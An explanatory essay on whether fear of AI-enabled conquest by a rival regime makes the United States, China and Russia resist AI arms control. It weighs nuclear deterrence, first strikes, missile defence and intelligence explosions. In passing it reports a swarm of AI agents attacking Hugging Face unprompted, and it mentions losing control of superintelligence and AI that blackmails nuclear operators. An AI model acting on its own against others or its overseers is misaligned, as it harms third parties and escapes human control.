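# Does the fear that a rival regime will use AI for conquest first make states resist arms control?

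## The claim and the ideas it rests on

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, and American politicians and company executives often call this rivalry a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental work. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect these statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that China is running the same race.

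Many people have proposed that governments restrain AI by agreement, as they have restrained nuclear weapons. One explanation for why the leading powers might refuse is that each fears conquest by a rival with an opposed form of government. The argument has four links:

1. A state that gained overwhelming AI power before its rivals could use it to conquer or subjugate them.
2. Democracies and autocracies each expect that the other would do so.
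3. No promise from the other side removes that fear.
4. Each side therefore prefers racing to limits.

Conquest would require what analysts call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed rivals. This is far more than a first-mover advantage, which is whatever a state gains by reaching a capability before its rival. Doubt that a rival will keep its promises is an example of a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

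The conclusion is weaker if any link in the argument fails. If nuclear weapons would still deter a state with far better AI, a government could live with coming second, and limits would look less risky. If Washington and Beijing each expected the other to spend its lead on economic growth, they would have little to fear from losing. If some arrangement could ensure that a promise was kept, the fear would matter less to policy. And a government could accept all these premises and still choose limits because it thinks the race is more dangerous than a rival's lead. Rendall and colleagues give the main reason for thinking so, which is that developers in a hurry could lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, and then neither state would win. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones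 hold, should give the whole argument about a 41 percent chance.

The claim is about what governments believe, so a false belief that AI will make conquest possible would produce the same refusals as a true one. Even if a step in the claim's reasoning failed, governments would still have other reasons to refuse limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat while American courts enforced the rules at home, and that China gains from slowing everyone else because it is behind. An American official could believe both without expecting anyone to conquer the United States. Dodge and Hochberg also write that China strongly favours AI arms control but wants the rules to bind only others. This fits awkwardly with the claim that both sides refuse.

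### Two versions of the fear

In the democratic version of the claim, a free country races to develop AI because it fears that a dictatorship will conquer it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home.

The reasoning is older than AI. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb ("the super"), advocates of a crash programme warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts that warning with the view of the programme's opponents, who thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Even if the two camps had agreed about Soviet intentions, they could still have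 split over the bomb because they disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be.

In the autocratic version, a ruling party races because it fears that democracies will overthrow it. A rival with much better AI might do this without an invasion, by trying to turn the population or the army against the rulers or by coercing them into giving up power. For those rulers, the result would be as final as losing a war. Beijing can cite American writing that supports this fear. As Rendall and colleagues read him, Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting its preferred safety regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. Aschenbrenner was a private citizen with a blog, so his essay shows that the idea circulates but is not evidence of US policy.

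Jervis argues that even if any strong neighbour is a potential threat, its form of government matters. Misplaced trust can end in the loss of sovereignty, and how much harm that does depends on who takes it. Life may stay much the same under a state with a compatible ideology, but not under an ideological enemy. He compares Austria and Britain after the Napoleonic Wars. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that revolutions abroad would stir up its own subjects, so its minister Metternich claimed a duty to supervise the governments of smaller states. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown itself.

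### The security dilemma

The two fears can strengthen each other even if neither government wants conquest for its own sake. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes its rival less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British thought it could only be meant for attacking them.

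Jervis uses two simple games to describe the problem. In the AI case, each of two governments can either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. The games differ only in how each government ranks its two best outcomes.

| Rank for each government | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both hold back | It races, the rival holds back |
| Second | It races, the rival holds back | Both hold back |
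| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It holds back, the rival races | It holds back, the rival races |

In the Stag Hunt, a government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. How sure it must be depends on how bad the worst outcome is, which is holding back while the rival races. Let the four outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 50 percent. If the worst outcome is conquest, worth −17 instead of 1, *p* must be above 95 percent. Both governments still want mutual restraint most, but misplaced trust would now do them more harm. Jervis thought the fear of that harm was the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

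In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, no amount of trust will stop the players from racing, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. An assurance is a promise or arrangement that convinces a rival it will be safe if it holds back. It can be enough for both sides to hold back in a Stag Hunt, but in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma it achieves nothing unless it also changes what each side stands to gain or lose. Whether an assurance would work between Washington and Beijing therefore depends on which game they are in.

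Misreading makes matters worse, because officials who know that their own motives are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows it too, and so they take its alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. An American official today could reason the same way about Chinese efforts to catch up in AI, and a Chinese official about American efforts to stay ahead. Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, made an early attempt to apply the security dilemma to AI in this way. Planners can also fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the Persian–Afghan border, which weighed the cases where Britain built, where Russia built and where both built,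 but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

In a competing theory, wars come from aggressive states rather than frightened ones. Jervis took this theory seriously in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, written as the Cold War ended. He wrote that if threats and insecurity led to war in 1914, British conciliation led to war twenty-five years later. He also thought it no accident that arms control made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet Union liberalised. The claim about AI can hold under either theory, because it requires only that each side expects the worst of the other. But the remedies differ, because reassurance may calm a frightened government and embolden an aggressive one.

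### What counts as arms control

Arms control covers much more than disarmament. The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, reprinted it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, lowering the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes, and anything that serves those interests could count as arms control. Krepon noted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that the concept included unilateral steps and tacit understandings as well as treaties, and that it could call for more of certain weapons as well as fewer. Henry Kissinger, for example, writing in the same period as Schelling and Halperin, wanted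 both sides to build retaliatory forces that a surprise attack could not destroy.

For AI, the relevant kind of arms control is agreed restraint between potential enemies on what they build, deploy or do, from a hotline to a binding ban. Under a definition that broad, a single hotline between Washington and Beijing would refute the claim that rival regimes resist arms control. The claim is therefore worth testing only if it is about particular limits.

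The claim also conflicts with what Jervis called the "fundamental postulate" of arms control, that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. The postulate is hardest to believe where one state's victory would mean the other's subjugation, which, according to the claim, is the case with the most powerful AI.

### Three kinds of limits

Some proposals concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) mentions calls for a treaty against lethal AI drones, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban on particular weapons is much narrower than an absolute ban on military AI, which *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, judged likely infeasible. Armies have reasons to want these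 weapons for battle, and so to refuse even a narrow ban, whether or not they think the weapons could subdue a nuclear power. Ferguson, who invests in AI companies, puts Ukraine's production and use of drones at 10,000 to 20,000 a day. He argues that weapons without crews can be smaller, faster and cheaper, and that only AI can react in time to an attack by thousands of them.

Other limits govern how armed forces use AI, whatever systems they own, such as a rule that humans must keep control of nuclear launch. Some statements are broader. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and China answered with its own Global AI Initiative. A rule about nuclear launch does little to change who leads in AI, so fear of conquest gives most governments little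 reason to reject it. The exception, which Rendall and colleagues raise, is a state behind in AI that fears a disarming first strike and wants its retaliation to be automatic. Several nations have given assurances that they won't hand launch decisions to machines, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automation, and a weaker state that is losing ground may find automation attractive.

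The claim fits best when the proposed limit is on developing the most capable systems at all, for instance through a pause. Ferguson thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to accept any such limit, largely because each would struggle to verify that the other was keeping an agreement. He argues that software and training data are easy to hide, and that inspections would invite espionage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, and suggests new models such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

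Legitimate and harmful uses of AI are hard to separate. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can switch from writing a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. A government that gives up the most capable models also gives up their commercial value, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that fear of conquest was the reason.

### The states and their labels

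The states at issue are the United States and its allies, China, and Russia. Ferguson names the United States and China as the two likely AI superpowers. Dodge and Hochberg say China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which most AI products run) and in the hardware to run them, while Ferguson thinks its industry is approaching parity. He writes that Russia lags badly at every layer of the technology, from semiconductors to models. But Russia still has its nuclear arsenal, and no state could claim a decisive strategic advantage without a way to counter it.

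"Democracy" and "autocracy" are rough labels for the two camps. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores political systems, downgraded the United States in 2026 from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. Pew Research Center reports that the American score for 2025 was 0.57, the lowest since 1965. V-Dem also counts Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries that have newly begun to move towards autocracy, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026). It classes both India and China as autocracies. Some on the right deride the institute as "Soros-funded", because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders (Stelter, 2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*). But the categories are blurry even on V-Dem's own count,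 since 113 of the 179 countries in Pew's tally are electoral democracies or electoral autocracies, the two groups on either side of the line between democracy and autocracy.

For most of the argument, a government's democracy score matters less than what its rival thinks of it. Being classed as a democracy does matter in one respect to the democratic version, which assumes that a democracy that won the AI race would remain one. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States.

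## Whether being first with AI would let one state subdue another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes the theoretical claim that some possible AI would give a superpower such an advantage from the practical claim that the United States could build that AI soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of racing usually leave both claims implicit, but a government has reason to race now only if the practical claim is true.

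### The case for a decisive advantage

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, his main historical example. A few months might be enough, he thought, if AI improved itself very quickly. He imagined billions of automated scientists making a century of progress in weapons in less than ten years. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

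The Gulf War is a poor model for conquest. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes a more careful version of the case. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader has much better conventional and cyber weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which even nuclear weapons no longer protect its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage.

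### Why nuclear weapons set the bar

The political scientist James Fearon made the main case against the idea that being first with AI would let one state subdue another in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his 2025 chapter in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, even while losing a war. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has not been able to stop the North's weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads.

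Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government facing overthrow cares a great deal. Being first with better AI might therefore help a state seize disputed territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, without helping it take over a nuclear-armed rival.

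To subdue a nuclear rival, the state leading in AI would have to escape retaliation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace assess three proposed ways to do this: finding and destroying all the rival's weapons at once, disabling its command networks, and shooting down whatever it launches.

How sure would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, contains a simple formula for this. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, V the value of success, and D the harm from retaliation if it fails. If we ignore the cost of mounting the strike, attacking pays only when

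V > D × (1 − π) / π

For an attack with a 50 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, the attacker must value the prize more than what it would lose in a nuclear war. With a 90 percent chance, it must value the prize at least a ninth as much as those losses, and with a 99 percent chance, about a hundredth as much. A government that puts a very high value on its own cities would want to be nearly certain of success.

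The model then treats AGI as a different case because it assumes that the state that falls behind cannot strike back. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same assumption when it describes an advantage so large that the logic of mutual destruction "dissolves". Both assume that coming second means being dominated, which is the point in dispute.

### AI that speeds up AI research

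If AI could do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and progress might become very fast, in what is called an intelligence explosion. This would make all the other routes to conquest easier, though it wouldn't conquer anyone by itself. For it to matter militarily, AI would have to replace human researchers almost completely, the improvements would have to continue without hitting a limit, and the results would have to reach weapons in the field.

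Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

There are still good reasons for doubt. Mateusz points out that we don't know what conditions such a feedback loop needs or where it would stop. Fearon objects that even if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm, somebody would have to build the factories, set up production, retrain the armed forces and make thousands of small decisions. People and organisations would disagree about those decisions however smart the AI was.

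Aschenbrenner's answer was that robots would do the building too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the more modest argument that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build large military systems quickly, while the laggard struggled to build countermeasures in time. This argument is stronger than one that relies on unknown wonder weapons, because it needs only cheaper versions of things that engineers already understand. But it works only if the laggard's costs stay high for long enough.

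### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon the other state could use to retaliate, almost at once. The hardest targets are submarines, missiles on trucks, bombers in the air and weapons in deep storage. Aschenbrenner expected better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but they also think AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could then attack them especially quickly.

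Specialists on submarines are more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar (listening for the sounds a submarine makes) would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) adds that a state can also use the new sensors and uncrewed vehicles to protect its own submarines. Because of ocean geography, he expects the technology to help protectors more than hunters over long periods.

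This might not hold if research sped up. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, navies would have capabilities not expected until the end of the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about submarines that take over a decade to build and are meant to serve until late in the century. It is unclear whether a navy could modify them to fix weaknesses that AI had found.

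A forecast about "the coming decades" is less reassuring if AI can do several decades of research in a few years. This weakens Stefanick's argument less, since faster research would improve hiding as well as finding. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* also concedes that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, although such innovation might start a dangerous arms race.

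An attacker would also have to do more than find the targets. Fearon argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody can rehearse the whole thing. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, and all of them had to work, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of success. This isn't an estimate of the true odds, because a real attacker would build in backups, but it shows how small chances of failure add up. The defender can make a strike harder still by deploying decoys, or by moving submarines into waters that hostile ships can't enter, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

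### Near-perfect missile defence

The leader could try to shoot down a rival's missiles in flight instead of destroying them on the ground. Aschenbrenner cited an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. He imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Against nuclear weapons, though, 99 percent may not be enough, because if one percent of 300 missiles got through, three could still hit cities. Fearon also thinks perfect defence is even harder than a perfect first strike, because the attacker can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or delivery methods other than missiles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. To be safe, the leader would have to block every route, including any the laggard invented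 after seeing the defence.

Supporters can fairly reply that the leader could combine the two methods. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, 15 would be left, and if defences then stopped 90 percent of those, one or two would get through on average. The leader could therefore come close to disarming its rival without a near-perfect strike or near-perfect defences. Fearon's chapter mostly considers the two methods separately, which leaves a real gap in his case.

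But one or two nuclear explosions in cities would still be a terrible loss, and the leader couldn't know in advance that there would be only one or two rather than ten. The plan also relies on huge networks of satellites for surveillance and missile defence, which pimpale accepts are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy at the scale required. A rival could watch them go into orbit and would have some time to respond.

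### Cyber attack on command systems

A state that leads in AI and has superhuman hacking ability might block a rival's order to launch its missiles instead of attacking the missiles themselves. For this to work, the attack would have to reach systems isolated from outside networks, disable every means of giving the order, and keep them disabled until the attacker had destroyed the rival's weapons or overthrown its government. Fearon stresses this last requirement because damage to communications is usually temporary.

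As a defence, he proposes isolating nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and using paper codes and strong encryption for messages that must still go by radio. Writers at Lawfare note that old technology may also help. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and the weapons and their launch systems are still fairly unsophisticated, so there may be less for an AI to hack.

Fearon admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, or national leaders. But he doubts that nuclear deterrence would be among a country's five biggest problems if an AI could do that.

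Conventional forces are more vulnerable. An AI that could clear intruders from its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's networks could help greatly in an ordinary war, at least for a while. If both sides had similar tools, neither could fully trust its own equipment, and Fearon thinks this might make both a little less willing to attack.

### Outgrowing the rival

The slowest route is economic. Aschenbrenner thought automation could push growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than the laggard's. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. The first will be only about 15 percent larger after seven months, but about ten times as large after ten years. A growth advantage therefore has to last for years, without the laggard copying it, before it makes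 much difference.

Even a tenfold economic advantage might not let one state subdue another. The American economy is far more than ten times the size of North Korea's, and the United States still can't safely invade. Economic power would help the leader in other ways, such as winning over allies or outspending its rival on conventional forces. But it would lead to conquest only if it paid for a way to neutralize the rival's nuclear weapons.

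### Whether superintelligence escapes these objections

Supporters can also say that all of this underestimates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable; people once found viruses hard to imagine. Our guesses about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be no better than a gorilla's guesses about how humans could defeat it.

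Fearon responds that if we assume AI could have any power we can think of, we can no longer compare policies. He adds that racing for such powers would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

I think both arguments have limits, but each qualifies a different claim. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that nuclear deterrence would survive every possible AI.

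 It is not evidence that a lead of a few months would be enough to defeat it.

### How long a lead would have to last

Every route depends on how long the leader stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one capability score. On that score, Chinese models trailed the best American models by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by at least four. This gap is the time published Chinese models took to match the test results of earlier American ones, and it doesn't measure military strength or how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec writes in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has models it doesn't release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

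Open models are those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Their lag behind the leading models measures how long a capability stays out of reach of everyone who can't build it, including Russia and smaller states.

A lead of four to seven months is short compared with the time it takes to build a major weapon. The United States formally began construction of its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, about 132 months later. If the leader's AI designed a weapon that took equally long to build, and the laggard had an equally good AI four to seven months later, the laggard would still have more than ten years to prepare before the weapon was ready. Even if the weapon took only two years to build, the laggard would have 17 to 20 months to work on countermeasures with AI as good as the AI that designed it.

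An intelligence explosion would change these numbers. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster, and the laggard's does the same seven months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 months at the old pace. The table shows the effect of different speed-ups. The last column assumes that construction accelerates as much as research does, which is generous to the leader.

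| Speed-up | Progress during a 4-month lead | Progress during a 7-month lead | Time to build an 11-year submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months | 132 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 13 months |
| 30 times | 10 years | 17.5 years | 4.4 months |
| 50 times | 16.7 years | 29.2 years | 2.6 months |

Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as saying that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely", which would be a tenfold speed-up. At that pace, a lead of four to seven months would equal three to six years of normal progress, well short of the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. To match that example, the leader would need either a lead of two to three years or, with a lead of only months, a speed-up of at least 34 times. If factories didn't speed up along with research, the leader would have excellent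 designs it couldn't yet build.

Theft could shorten the lead further. Aschenbrenner himself thought that security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the weights of an automated AI researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. He was arguing for better security, but the risk of theft also makes it less certain that the first state to start an intelligence explosion would stay ahead. A thief would still need enough chips and electricity to run what it had stolen. Aschenbrenner thought China was well placed on electricity, at least, because in ten years it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

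Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, suggests that China's leaders might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy its work through espionage and try to put the technology to better use. Leaders who thought this way wouldn't regard coming second as fatal.

### Why the belief matters even if it is false

On current evidence, a lead of a few months would probably not let the United States or China subdue the other. A lead that short could be enough if research and manufacturing both sped up enormously and the leader kept its secrets. But governments act on what they believe, and Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually coming or what it can do.

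The uncertainty also affects the two sides differently. Nobody can test a disarming strike in advance, so a sensible leading state would hesitate to launch one even if it thought the odds were good, and the lagging state can't rule one out. A 50 percent chance of success would give the leading state a strong reason not to try, while the lagging state would have a strong reason to worry about even a 10 percent chance of being disarmed. Both could therefore want to race even though neither would dare to attack.

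False beliefs can also make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear powers are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely cause of war than a planned attack. The same fear could tempt a state into a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

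According to Mateusz, two countries racing for an advantage that doesn't exist could both build much more powerful military AI without either becoming able to dominate the other. They could end up in a new standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on each side.

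## What each side expects the other to do with an AI lead

A government that fears coming second in AI must have some idea of what the winner would do. The winner could use its lead for deterrence, making others unwilling to attack it. It could seek dominance, forcing other states to accept its terms on trade, territory or the rules for AI. Or it could pursue regime change, removing a rival's government. Few people on either side propose traditional conquest with an occupying army, but talk of regime change can cause the same fear.

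### What Americans have proposed to do with a lead

In "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States first achieve dominance and then reach a settlement with China. It would build a "healthy lead", part of which it could use to make superintelligence safe. Once it was clear that it would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if Beijing accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. As written, this deal would leave the Communist Party in power. Rendall and colleagues read the proposal more harshly, as counting on intimidation or overthrow. Their reading is also fair, because the offer works only if Beijing fears the consequences of refusing.

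The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission suggested supporting its proposed AGI programme with long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. It did not specify what the United States should do with AGI after acquiring it, so Chinese officials who read the recommendation have to guess how the United States would use it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has changed his position more than once. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", as the analyst Paul Triolo recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). By October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would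 use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, offered to more and more countries in return for their support. This would isolate the remaining adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would hold a lasting advantage.

Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the strategy as a peaceful route to Chinese democracy. In his account, the benefits of AI would first give autocracies a reason not to attack democracies. AI would then get past censorship and improve education until the Chinese people themselves achieved democratic reforms. On this reading, the plan has all three aims: to deter autocracies with better weapons, to set the terms on which they can share in AI, and eventually to see their political systems give way to democracy.

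Amodei's later essays still supported a coalition of democracies but were blunter about its opponents. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. It also called for absolute bans on using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for tighter chip controls and for democracies to share supply chains while denying their adversaries access, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His company, Anthropic, similarly argued that year that democracies "must lead" in AI, and warned against an authoritarian triumph built on American computing power.

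In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

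The last step departs from the 2024 plan, in which China would receive an offer once it was isolated and outmatched. In the 2026 plan, democracies would approach China while the race was still open. But Amodei still promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he urged Washington to strengthen chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, as Chen reported for Reuters in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. He told CBS News that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China did not slow down too. A second part followed, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

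Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei's proposal is meant to make democracies safe, but if it worked, it would alarm Beijing for the same reason that a Chinese lead alarms Washington.

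### What the US government's own strategies contain

The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has been much less clear about what that dominance is for. Its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), mentions China twice, neither time in connection with Beijing's political goals, as Dodge and Hochberg complain. In the National Security Strategy of November 2025, the administration treated China largely as an economic challenge, though it also wanted enough military superiority to deter a war over Taiwan. It said it did not wish to impose democracy on countries with different traditions. In the 2026 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "a decent peace" was possible on terms that favoured Americans but that China could "accept and live under".

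Dodge and Hochberg dismiss that last sentence as empty, because China will decide for itself what peace it can accept. Even so, in these documents the administration describes technological dominance and military deterrence, and does not call for removing the Chinese government. The people who hope to change China's political system with AI are in or near the AI industry.

A cautious Chinese official might treat Amodei's essays as a guide to where American policy could go, even if they are a poor guide to what it is now. Company leaders can't declare war or sign treaties, but they do lobby the government, and his company, Anthropic, has held a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder. Washington also already restricts chip exports, as Amodei and Anthropic want.

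### Why Beijing and Moscow might expect regime change

Chinese leaders feared subversion by the West long before they worried about AI. In 2013 the Communist Party's leadership circulated an internal notice, known as Document No. 9, warning officials against Western constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society and the Western idea of a free press. In 2022 Xi Jinping urged the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states that includes Russia, to stop foreign powers from starting "colour revolutions", popular uprisings like those that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine. The Chinese government has applied the same concern to AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

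An "eternal 1991" sounds very different to people who hold these views. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up, although the country had thousands of nuclear warheads and no foreign army had invaded. Document No. 9 describes something close to Corr's peaceful democratisation as an attack.

The argument that nuclear weapons would protect a state that fell behind in AI is much weaker when the threat is a slow change in what people believe. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion or a disarming strike, but such a change may involve no clear attack to answer. A ruling party could therefore think its missiles were safe and still fear a rival's lead. But a lead for democracies abroad wouldn't necessarily weaken China's ruling party at home, because the government controls which AI models the public may legally use and can itself use AI for censorship and surveillance.

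Russia's leaders have published similar fears. Their 2014 Military Doctrine lists as dangers to the country the overthrow of legitimate governments in neighbouring states and their replacement by hostile ones. It also lists missile defences and long-range precision weapons, which they thought could upset the nuclear balance. President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead, though people often quote the remark as a declaration of intent. Since Russia is far behind in AI, the remark can be read at least as plausibly as an expression of worry about a rival's lead.

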